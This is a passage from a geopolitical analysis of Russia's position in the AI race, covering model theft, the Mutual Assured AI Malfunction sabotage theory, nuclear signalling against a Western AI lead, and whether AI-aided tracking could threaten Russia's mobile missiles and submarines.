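Russia uses AI more directly in older kinds of campaign. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found a network of TikTok accounts that spread AI-generated attacks on Moldova's president and ruling party. According to World Finance, the accounts had a combined 158,556 followers and more than 26.3 million interactions, but these figures don't show whether the material changed any votes. To affect the AI race this way, Russia would have to turn voters against data centres, chip controls or cooperation with Washington. That is conceivable, since a coalition of democracies depends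 on elections. But Western citizens already argue about these issues, so it would be hard to tell what Russia had added.

### Stealing a model

The Soviet Union dealt with Western export controls partly by stealing technology. KCSI, a centre for the study of intelligence at King's College London, argues that Russia is doing so again. A trained model is an attractive target because a thief can copy it, whereas machine tools and chips have to be physically moved across a border.

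Russian intelligence already uses other countries' models. KCSI describes malware from APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, that requested commands from a version of Qwen during an attack. The American company Hugging Face hosted the model. Google and OpenAI have both reported Russian state hackers using their chatbots to help write malicious code. KCSI takes the Qwen case as a sign that Russia cannot build an equivalent, but that may be reading too much into it. A model of that size runs on one or two graphics cards, and a hacker might prefer a public service because the traffic looks ordinary. KCSI's claim that an intelligence service can do harm with AI it did not invent is better supported.

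A stolen frontier model would be a bigger prize, but Russia would still need the computers to run it. Developers keep the size of their best models secret, but if one has 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, it needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone. The larger version of the A100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 25 chips could just hold the parameters, and about 32 would leave some memory for running the model. Chervonenkis, with 1,592 such chips, could run about 50 copies. The two largest American AI data centres together, with the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s, could run more than 65,000.

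Each copy can serve a number of users at once, so 50 copies would be plenty for a team of hackers, weapons designers or analysts, but too few to use the model across the Russian economy or to set tens of thousands of AI researchers to work on its successor. The model's original owner would also release something better within months, and Russia, which lacks the hardware to train a successor, would have to steal again. Theft could therefore give Russia a dangerous tool for narrow purposes without ending the bloc's lead.

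### Sabotage as deterrence

If Russia could neither match nor copy the bloc's AI, it might threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, base a theory of deterrence on this kind of threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

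Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The state might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate to everyone else, so rivals have good reason to stop the project before it finishes. They can start with spying, then move to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and as a last resort attack data centres physically or threaten other things the state values. A government that expects this will either not try to build superintelligence or agree to inspections to show that it isn't trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they realise it.

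Amodei wants the entente to build a lead in AI and use it for military superiority, which is close to the bid for dominance that rivals would sabotage under MAIM. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, those rivals would act before the coalition could pressure them with that superiority or offer them a share of AI's benefits.

One objection to MAIM is that rivals may not be able to see what they are supposed to stop, which the American political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called its observability problem. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether it is training a dangerous model or answering users' questions, and a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm without any new building. A state could attack an ordinary company by striking too early, or act too late by waiting for certainty. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spies can get into most AI companies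 and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Spying may well work on today's companies, but it would work less well on a secret government project, the kind that would worry Moscow most.

Developers can also harden their projects or spread them across more sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that no one can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions. Ukraine's October strikes support their point about vulnerability. They hit sites with about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*. But dispersal weakens this reply. If the bloc divided its computing power equally among 20 sites and an attacker destroyed two,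 it would lose a tenth. With total capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI's figures for chip sales suggest, the bloc would recover that loss in about six weeks. Even losing half would set it back only nine months. Sabotage on this scale would delay the bloc, and an attacker who wanted to keep it from winning would have to go on attacking.

Covert sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. It works best when the victim mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault, such as a software bug, but then the victim learns nothing about the saboteur's resolve.

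The threat of retaliation could also deter Russia from attacking the bloc's AI projects. The bloc could announce that it would treat such an attack like one on any other vital asset, and respond with cyberattacks, more help for Ukraine or military force. MAIM works only if the attacker fears the rival's AI more than the response. A state might accept retaliation if it felt sure it was about to lose everything, but it is more likely to have only a suspicion, which might not be enough.

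### How much damage Russia could do

European governments have attributed enough sabotage to Russia to allow a rough judgement of its abilities. Moscow routinely denies such charges.

The European Union blamed Russia for the cyberattack that disabled part of Viasat's satellite network on the day of the 2022 invasion and cut off users in several member states. Britain and the United States attributed the destructive 2017 malware NotPetya to the Russian military. The malware targeted Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Dutch military intelligence warned in April 2026 that Russia was using AI to speed up its cyberattacks and that the threat would grow, according to World Finance.

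Physical sabotage has been cruder. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in May 2025 that Russian intelligence had ordered the fire that destroyed a large Warsaw shopping centre a year earlier. Lithuanian prosecutors linked Russian military intelligence to parcels that caught fire in the European delivery network in 2024. Both targets had little protection, and investigators said the attackers were hired amateurs.

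This record shows that Russia is willing to act inside NATO countries and can seriously damage civilian systems, though NotPetya suggests that it cannot always control the damage. A campaign against frontier AI would require Russia to disable a closely guarded site, assess the result and do it again, which it did not have to do in any of these cases. The attacks on property also took place in Europe, while most of the leading data centres are in the United States, where Russia would find physical sabotage harder and riskier. The European companies that supply chipmakers are easier to reach, and damaging them could delay the bloc. It would also set back China's hopes of buying their equipment.

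### Is MAIM about Russia?

Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about superpowers, and their worked example is an American project that China tries to stop. But they say a state can expect sabotage if "any" rival finds its project unacceptably dangerous. That includes Russia, because a country does not need frontier AI to interfere with someone else's.

The "mutual" part of MAIM fits Russia badly because Russia has very little frontier AI to lose. China and the United States each have projects that the other could damage, so each has a reason to hold back. To deter Russia, the Western bloc would have to threaten something other than GigaChat, and it has already used up many of its economic penalties. Russia may therefore be bolder than China about small, deniable attacks. But Russia can't offer to stop a dangerous project of its own in exchange for Western restraint, and that exchange is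 how MAIM is supposed to lead to inspections and a stable settlement.

Russia might therefore gain more from China's ability to sabotage American AI than from its own. If China frightened the United States into slowing down, Russia would benefit without taking the risk itself. But Russia would have no say in when China decided that American promises were enough and dropped the threat.

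## What can nuclear signalling achieve against an AI lead?

Russia has roughly as many nuclear warheads as the United States, so nuclear weapons are one area where it can face a Western AI bloc as an equal. Nuclear signalling consists of statements, doctrine changes, exercises, tests and deployments intended to make an opponent fear nuclear use. Russia's signals have probably slowed some Western arms deliveries to Ukraine but have not stopped them. Stopping another state's progress in AI would be harder still, and Russia does not seem to have tried.

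### What the doctrine covers

Putin approved the current version of Russia's nuclear doctrine in November 2024, as Ukraine tested his warnings by firing longer-range American missiles into the Bryansk region, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

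| Condition for nuclear use | Could a rival's AI lead meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies | No |
| Use of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces or facilities abroad | No |
| Actions affecting critical state or military infrastructure, if its loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Not by itself, though an AI-assisted cyberattack might |
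| Conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity | Only if the bloc attacked |
| Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border | Only if the bloc attacked |

All five conditions require an adversary to do something to Russia or its allies, so building a better AI model does not meet any of them. The condition on infrastructure comes closest to covering AI because "actions" is broad enough to include hacking. If the bloc used advanced AI to break into the network that carries Russian launch orders, Moscow could cite this condition. But it would be responding to the break-in, and would have equal grounds if the hackers had not used AI.

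The doctrine also lists ten military risks that nuclear deterrence should neutralise. These are reasons for Russia to keep its arsenal ready, and none of them is by itself a ground for using it:

- an adversary's weapons of mass destruction
- its missile defences, shorter-range missiles, precision and hypersonic weapons, combat drones and directed-energy weapons
- forces with nuclear delivery systems massed near Russia or its allies
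- anti-satellite weapons and strike systems in space
- nuclear weapons stationed in non-nuclear states
- new or larger military coalitions whose infrastructure moves up to Russia's borders
- attempts to cut off part of Russian territory
- attacks on sites that could cause an environmental disaster
- large exercises near the border
- the uncontrolled spread of weapons of mass destruction

The document does not mention AI. Its second item would cover AI-guided combat drones in Poland but not the data centre where their software was trained. The item on coalitions does not fit Pax Silica or the Quad's AI programme, since neither is moving military bases towards Russia. Another clause treats aggression by one member of a coalition as aggression by all of them, but this would matter to an AI bloc only after one of its members had attacked.

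Some of the doctrine's wording resembles Putin's statements on AI. The 2020 edition, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, allowed nuclear use if a conventional attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The 2024 edition lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Life.ru reported that Putin used the older phrase in April 2026 in a remark about keeping pace with global change. He was telling Russian officials to modernise. A nervous Western reader could take the phrase as a warning, but both editions require an armed attack for nuclear use.

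Russia's nuclear doctrine does not bind the president. He alone decides on nuclear use, he can revise the doctrine, and one of its stated principles is to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of any strike. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), treats the 2024 edition as an attempt to frighten NATO states out of helping Ukraine. If that is right, the absence of AI suggests that the Kremlin was not then trying to use nuclear threats against AI development, because it had just rewritten the list of actions it wanted to deter. It may add AI to a later edition.

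### Have Russian officials made the link?

Putin's clearest public remarks on AI and nuclear weapons together, at the Valdai forum on 1 October 2026, were about putting machines in charge of launches. He told the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a warning of five American missiles, suspected a fault and did not report it as an attack. Putin said everything could have turned out differently with AI in Petrov's place, according to 72news.ru's *Путин рассказал, как советский ракетчик предотвратил начало ядерной войны в 1983 году* (2026). The state broadcaster Vesti quotes him as calling the limits on AI in security a question of humanity's survival.

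Putin went too far in claiming that "any algorithm" would have taken the signal as grounds for retaliation. Petrov later explained that a real American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and a programmer could include that rule in an algorithm. Still, Putin's concern is serious, and it applies to Russia's own command system as much as to any other.

In the same speech, Putin made a nuclear threat of the usual kind. According to RIA Novosti Crimea, he said that if anyone attacked Russia directly, the question of using every weapon it has would arise "inevitably and immediately". He also discussed AI that day but did not threaten retaliation over it. Eight weeks later, at AI Journey, he said Russia must never let anyone use the new technologies against its interests, according to the Serbian newspaper Kurir, but again made no threat.

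Other Russians have linked AI and nuclear weapons more loosely. Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank told Reuters in November 2025 that AI was "like a nuclear project" and that countries with their own language models were forming a new "nuclear club", in which he included Russia. He was talking about influence and prestige. Yuri Knutov, a military commentator, told Argumenty i Fakty that AI could break missile codes and prevent a nuclear launch, and that the American company Palantir and others were working on this. He does not speak for the state, and the article gives no evidence for the claim.

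No senior Russian official is publicly known to have threatened nuclear use because another state was ahead in AI. Someone may have argued for it in a Russian military journal, but it is not a regular theme of Kremlin speeches. Western writers make the connection much more often. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence. MAIM rests on the same comparison. These analysts think a Russian nuclear threat against an AI lead is possible, but there is little sign that Moscow has adopted the idea.

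### How such a threat could work

Russia cannot convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war over AI, because American retaliation would destroy it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described a way round this problem, "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state using this approach deliberately makes an unintended war more likely, for example by putting its forces on alert, taking warheads out of storage or flying bombers close to the other side. A radar operator may then misread a signal, or a commander may exceed his orders. Both sides are in danger until one gives way, so the contest favours whichever can bear the risk longer.

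Nuclear signalling might work even if it is almost entirely a bluff. Suppose a bloc values its AI lead at 5, giving it up at 0 and nuclear war at minus 1,000. If the bloc believes that keeping its lead adds a probability *p* of war, the expected value of doing so is 5 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*. This falls to zero, the value of giving up the lead, when *p* is 5/1,005, or about 0.5 per cent. Russia would therefore only have to persuade the bloc that the added chance of war was more than about one in 200.

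The result depends heavily on the numbers, though. If the bloc expects AI to be as powerful as Amodei does, it might value the lead at 100, which raises the break-even risk to about 9 per cent. Valuing surrender at 0 also favours Russia, because China would take the lead if the United States stopped and China did not. If that outcome is valued at minus 50, the bloc should accept a risk of up to 5.5 per cent even for a lead worth only 5. The more decisive AI looks, the more danger the bloc will accept to stay ahead. Russia might also accept more danger if it thought it was about to become defenceless.

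Suppose Russia would lose 5 units from the bloc's AI lead and 1,000 from a war. If it does nothing, it loses 5. If it creates a 0.5 per cent risk of war and the bloc carries on anyway, its expected loss is about 10. Assuming Russia loses nothing if the bloc backs down, the gamble makes sense only if Russia thinks the bloc is at least as likely as not to do so.

### Why an AI lead is a poor target

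Schelling's method worked best when one side could name an act and check whether the other had stopped it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles, President Kennedy demanded their removal, and the Soviet Union shipped them home while the Americans watched.

An AI lead grows one model and one data centre at a time. If the lead worth 5 comes in a hundred equal steps, each step is worth 0.05, and an added risk of one in 20,000 would outweigh it. Each step is therefore easier to deter in theory but not in practice, because no government can signal a danger that small and nobody would believe that Russia was ready for a nuclear crisis over one more data centre. Schelling later compared this problem to a child who is told to stay out of the water, puts his feet in, and then wades a little deeper while his parent tries to decide when he has disobeyed.

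Moscow could set its own red line, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the American proposal on frontier models, would come too late because Grok 4 used about five times as much in 2025. A higher limit would have the same observability problem as MAIM, because outsiders cannot count the FLOP used inside a data centre.

A halt would also have to last. The Soviet Union had to remove its missiles from Cuba only once, but a bloc that stopped work on AI could resume the next month with everything its engineers had learned. To enforce the halt, Russia would have to maintain the risk of war. If that risk were 0.5 per cent a month, it would add up to about 16 per cent over three years, for Russians as well as everyone else.

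The United States and its allies would be very unlikely to accept a Russian demand that only they stop, because it would amount to handing the lead to China. Extending the demand to China would threaten Russia's most important partner.

These objections are much weaker if the bloc uses its lead to attack Russia, or if Moscow becomes convinced that AI is about to make its arsenal useless. Russia would then have less to lose by escalating, and the bloc would have good reason to believe Russia might do so.

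### The record of nuclear threats

Schelling distinguished deterrence, persuading an opponent not to do something, from compellence, making it do something or stop what it is already doing. A Russian warning not to attack its nuclear command system would be deterrence. The United States already leads in AI, so a demand that it give up the lead would be compellence.

The American political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but do little to help a state force others to change their behaviour. In an earlier study of more than 200 threats meant to force such changes, made between 1918 and 2001, they found that those of nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. They explain this partly by the consequences a country would face if it carried out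 a nuclear threat. A target can believe that a country would accept those consequences to survive, but not for something less important.

By contrast, Matthew Kroenig, another American political scientist, found in 2013 that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win a nuclear crisis. Even if he is right, this gives Russia no advantage over the United States, whose arsenal is about the same size. Russian threats might work better against a bloc member that has no nuclear weapons, such as Japan or the Netherlands. They could frighten its voters, but the United States protects both countries, so the crisis would soon involve Washington.

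The statistics also cover few cases that resemble a lead in AI. One of the closest is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. Moscow feared that American technology would make its missiles less effective. It campaigned against the programme, planned cheaper countermeasures and, at the Reykjavik summit of 1986, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine the research to laboratories. He refused, and the Soviet Union did not go to the brink of war over it. The United States never built a working shield, so nobody knows what Moscow would have done if it had.

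NATO's enlargement is a good, more recent test because the doctrine lists the growth of hostile coalitions as a risk. When Finland and Sweden considered joining in April 2022, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, warned that there could be no more talk of a nuclear-free Baltic. Both countries joined anyway. A Western AI bloc would threaten Russia less directly than an alliance that had gained a long land border with it.

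### What the threats over Ukraine achieved

Three days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Putin ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto special alert. NATO has not sent troops to fight for Ukraine, but this is weak evidence that the signal worked, because President Biden had ruled out sending American troops the previous December. The existence of Russia's nuclear arsenal probably restrained him more than anything Putin said about it.

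The effect on arms deliveries is easier to see. The United States first sent Ukraine long-range rocket launchers in mid-2022, agreed to send Abrams tanks in January 2023, and backed the transfer of F-16 fighters that May. It supplied ATACMS missiles that autumn and allowed Ukraine to fire them deep into Russia a year later. Western officials hesitated over each step, partly because they feared escalation.

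Researchers disagree about whether Russia's nuclear threats have worked. Keir Giles argued in a 2023 Chatham House report that they had constrained Western help to Ukraine. Anna Clara Arndt, Liviu Horovitz and Michal Onderco described Russia's nuclear coercion as a failure in the title of an article published the same year. Janice Gross Stein, a Canadian political scientist, described the Biden administration as learning by sending somewhat stronger weapons and watching how Moscow responded.

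These accounts are compatible, since Russia delayed the weapons deliveries but failed to stop them. It is uncertain how much of the delay came from nuclear fear, because Ukrainians also had to train on the equipment, Western armies had limited stocks, and governments argued about the cost. In Stein's account, each weapon that arrived without a nuclear response made Russia's next warning less frightening.

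A delay would help Russia less in AI than it did in Ukraine, where six months without new missiles let Russian troops dig in and move their depots. Six months without new American models would mainly help those with enough chips to catch up, above all China.

The autumn of 2022 is also a test of the 0.5 per cent calculation. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukraine trapped Russian troops around Kherson. That is a hundred times the figure in the example, yet Washington warned Moscow of severe consequences and went on arming Ukraine. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate concerned a battlefield weapon used in Ukraine, not a war that would destroy American cities, and because abandoning Ukraine would have had its own drawbacks. But the episode shows that a government can believe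 the nuclear risk is serious and still not give in.

Since then Russia has put up with several things that its doctrine seems to warn against. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of the bombers that form part of its nuclear forces. Infobae's *Putin habló tras la cumbre con Trump y Xi en Shenzhen* (2026) reports that Ukraine hit the Crimean bridge three times in the week of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, bringing down about 270 metres of its roadway. The doctrine lists "blocking access to vital transport communications" among its risks, and Moscow considers Crimea part of Russia. Putin promised a "much more painful" response and refused to negotiate a truce on infrastructure. He seems unlikely to treat an American training run as more provocative than these attacks.

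Trump's record supports either side less than it seems to. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, an essay in a Columbia University journal, reports that Trump delayed major weapons deliveries and sanctions for nine months before imposing his first big sanctions on Russia in October 2025. The essay treats the sanctions as a defeat for nuclear blackmail, but by its own account Putin had held Trump off with promises of negotiations, which are a different tool from nuclear threats. The verdict was also premature, since Trump had again rejected new sanctions by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

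### New weapons and an expired treaty

Russia has usually answered a technological lead by building a weapon that gets around it. In March 2018 Putin presented six new strategic weapons in response to American missile defence, according to *Nuclear Propulsion and Strategic Balance*, an article in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and, in Putin's description, unlimited range. Poseidon is an unmanned, nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel up to 10,000 kilometres. Both can carry nuclear warheads.

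Russia announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon within four days in October 2025. Its top general, Valery Gerasimov, said Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. That official claim implies a speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, similar to an airliner's. Poseidon would be slower still, needing almost three days to cover its full range even at 150 kilometres an hour. Weapons that take hours or days to arrive are poorly suited to a surprise attack, but if they survived one, Russia could use them to retaliate.

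The tests therefore reinforce a threat that people already believed, that Russia would retaliate if attacked, but they do not give Russia a new way to demand that an opponent stop what it is doing. If they were also meant to soften American policy, they failed. Washington kept its new sanctions on Russian oil companies, and the day after Putin announced the Poseidon test, Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis". His energy secretary later said this would not involve nuclear explosions. If Russia's threats prompt the United States to improve its arsenal, Russia will have another arms race to pay for.

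The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 and offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year. The treaty expired in February 2026. Later that month, he called the development of Russia's nuclear forces an "absolute priority", according to AFP's *Putin says developing Russia's nuclear forces 'absolute priority'* (2026). At Valdai in October, he said that these forces were 98 per cent modernised and that Russia's offers of talks on restraining the arms race had gone unanswered.

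The expiry of New START gives Moscow more freedom to signal, since it can add warheads to existing missiles without breaking an agreement. The United States can do the same, and it has a much bigger economy. Russia has also lost a treaty in which Washington formally accepted it as an equal. It could in theory offer new limits on warheads in return for limits on Western AI, much as the Soviet Union offered missile cuts in 1986 if the United States confined its missile-defence research to the laboratory. Putin has not publicly proposed such a trade.

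### A seat in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, exactly two years after the date on the doctrine, Putin met Trump and Xi in a villa in Shenzhen. It was the first three-way meeting of the countries' leaders and lasted an hour and a half. Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Russia did not earn its place beside the two leading AI countries through its AI industry.

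Without its more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, Russia would have been an unlikely third participant in the meeting with Trump and Xi. Putin gave the three countries' permanent seats on the UN Security Council as a reason for the format, in the transcript published by the nationalist newspaper Zavtra. The size of Russia's arsenal explains more, because Britain and France also have permanent seats and nuclear weapons but were not invited. Trump opened the meeting by saying the three were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing nuclear weapons. The arsenal is not the whole explanation, since Trump also wanted to end the war in Ukraine, and Putin credited Xi with proposing the meeting.

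Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Reuters that the seat had brought Putin "credibility and escape from pariah status". The practical results were slight. The joint declaration covered UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials in international courts, and nuclear weapons. The point on immunity suits Putin personally, because the International Criminal Court has a warrant out for his arrest. On nuclear weapons, the three repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks, but set no date.

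Trump, Xi and Putin did not agree to negotiate nuclear cuts. China, with more than 600 warheads, sees little reason to accept limits alongside countries that have over 5,000 each. IBTimes UK's *Trump, Xi and Putin Hold First-Ever Trilateral Summit* reports that Beijing had said beforehand the talks would focus partly on "enabling strategic stability in major-country relations". Strategic stability normally means that no nuclear power would gain by striking first, but the declaration contains no specific measures to bring this about. Putin admitted that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

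AI is not among the four points. According to Prime, Putin said the leaders had generally agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI to prevent threats to security, but he did not name the uses. Trump described an understanding with Xi that having guardrails for AI was good. Russia's nuclear arsenal had secured it a place at the meeting, but there is no sign that Putin used the meeting to ask for limits on anyone's AI.

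Putin might do better with a narrower request. He could ask for a three-way version of the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of that understanding, but Putin's story about Petrov supports the same principle, and the promised dialogue on nuclear risks would be a natural place to discuss it. The United States could agree without slowing its AI development.

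## Could advanced AI weaken Russia's nuclear deterrent?

Russia's nuclear weapons protect it from a stronger opponent only if enough of them would survive an attack to strike back, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. The United States is the only likely member of a Western AI bloc with an arsenal large enough to try a disarming attack, and AI could help it find weapons that Russia now hides. Destroying all of them still looks out of reach for many years, but Russia might take dangerous precautions long before such an attack became possible.

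### What an attacker would have to destroy

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 4,400 warheads for its forces and about 1,020 retired ones awaiting dismantlement. About 1,796 of the warheads are on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. These estimates are less certain than they used to be because Russia has not shared its own figures since September 2022.

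The table draws on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*. The split between silos and mobile launchers follows from its warhead count for each type of missile.

| Force | Size | Deployed warheads | Main difficulty for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 126 | About 334 | Hitting them before they launch |
| Missiles on mobile launchers | 198 | About 558 | Finding them once they leave their garrisons |
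| Submarines | 13 boats, 208 missiles | About 704 | Finding the boats at sea |
| Bombers | 60 | About 200 | Catching them on the ground |

An attacker would have to find Russia's mobile launchers and submarines, destroy them and the silos almost simultaneously, block launch orders to any that survived, and shoot down any missiles Russia still launched. Bombers would pose the least difficulty because they normally stand at known airfields without nuclear weapons aboard. A Ukrainian drone raid destroyed seven of them in June 2025.

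Silos cannot be hidden, so their missiles survive an attack only if the concrete withstands it or they launch before the warheads arrive. The American political scientist Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), calculates that two American warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance now, because they typically miss by about 120 metres rather than 183. That implies an 80 per cent chance for each warhead, so adding a third would raise the combined chance to 99.2 per cent. Firing three at each of 126 silos would take 378 warheads and leave one silo intact on average.

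That gain came from better guidance, not AI, and it does not shorten a missile's flight time. A land-based missile needs almost 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia, and Russia keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes, so the attacker might hit empty silos. Submarines could fire missiles on lower, faster paths. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, says that such missiles could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, though some Russian silos are far from any open sea.

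### Finding the mobile launchers

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Press's later paper added AI to the argument. Radar satellites can track moving vehicles, and ground sensors can pick up a launcher's vibrations or radiation. Together they collect far more data than human analysts can examine, but a trained model can search it for faint signs of a launcher.

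Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, accept much of this. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", they mostly concluded that AI would not end nuclear deterrence. In a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that AI might still make the area an attacker had to search and bombard orders of magnitude smaller.

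But an attacker that finds a mobile launcher could still miss it, because the launcher can move before the missile arrives. Suppose the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where a satellite last saw it, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead wrecks every launcher within 5 kilometres, it covers 79 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least 16 warheads for one launcher. For all 198 launchers it would need almost 3,200, twice as many as New START allowed the United States to deploy. If the flight took ten minutes, four warheads would cover the smaller circle, and the total would fall to about 800.

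AI could reduce these numbers further by predicting the launcher's route, since a heavy truck has to keep to roads and firm ground. Sending the missile new coordinates in flight would also help it hit a moving launcher, but according to Press, American nuclear weapons generally do not rely on outside signals, partly because an enemy could use the same link to corrupt them. Getting the full benefit of better tracking would therefore require weapons that can receive such updates, as well as better software.

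Russia's launchers would be most likely to survive an attack during a crisis, when Russia had already sent them into the countryside. A surprise attack in peacetime would catch many of them in garrisons whose positions are well known. This is a weakness, but the attacking government would be starting a nuclear war without being forced to.

Russia can also hide its mobile launchers cheaply by covering roads with netting, moving the launchers at night or under cloud, and building decoys. Kristensen and colleagues report that at least five of Russia's mobile-missile divisions have Peresvet lasers, possibly to blind spy satellites. None of these measures requires frontier AI, so Russia's lag in language models matters less for hiding launchers than in most parts of the AI contest.

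Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that AI may improve deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine" and allows deterrence to hold, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Hendrycks and colleagues instead list a "fog of war machine" among the inventions that could upset the nuclear balance, along with a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. The disagreement is partly about who has the machine. It would steady deterrence if Russia used it to protect its launchers, but weaken deterrence if an attacker used it to conceal preparations for a strike.

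### Submarines

Kristensen and colleagues assume that two of Russia's 13 missile submarines are under repair at any time and that the other 11 carry 64 warheads each. One submarine that escaped could therefore fire as many warheads as 21 mobile launchers.

Seawater stops radar and most other signals. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but currents, temperature layers and the seabed distort it, and ships add noise. AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues, such as a sound, the small disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the faint wake a submerged submarine may leave on the surface. Pimpale proposes a large fleet of satellites with radar to spot the wakes, and with lasers that could detect a submarine down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow it.

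The lasers need clear weather, though, and most underwater drones cannot stay out for long or report back covertly over long distances. Russia's Northern Fleet operates from the Arctic, where sea ice would hide a wake and block a laser. Winter-Levy also points out that Russian submarines tend to stay near home, where Russia can guard them with its own underwater sensors and interfere with anyone else's.

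The historical record is less comforting for Moscow. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press rely on that experience. According to a critical review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the experience shows how vulnerable submarines were and could be, but not how vulnerable they are now. The evidence that could settle this is secret. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

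### Why nearly perfect is not enough

Suppose Russia has hidden 100 launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability 0.9. Ten survive on average. If the probability rises to 0.99, one survives on average, and the chance that at least one survives is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a probability of 0.9999 against each. Russia has 198 mobile launchers, so a probability of 0.99 leaves an 86 per cent chance that at least one survives. Most of these launchers carry a Yars missile with three warheads, each with a yield of perhaps 100 kilotons, roughly seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

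This calculation wrongly treats the launchers as independent of each other, although they share a command system. If a cyberattack had a 99 per cent chance of silencing the whole force and otherwise failed completely, an average of one launcher in 100 would still be able to fire, as before. But the chance that at least one could fire would drop from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, and if the attack failed, all 100 could.

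Shared failures can also ruin the attack. A decoy that fools the attacker's software in one forest will probably fool it in the next. Suppose the strike normally destroys 99.9 per cent of the launchers, but one time in ten the Russians have found a way to deceive the tracking system and the strike destroys only 90.9 per cent. The average is still 99 per cent. The chance that any launcher survives is now about 19 per cent, and in just over half of those cases about nine are left. The attacker cannot find out beforehand whether the Russians can deceive the system, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target.

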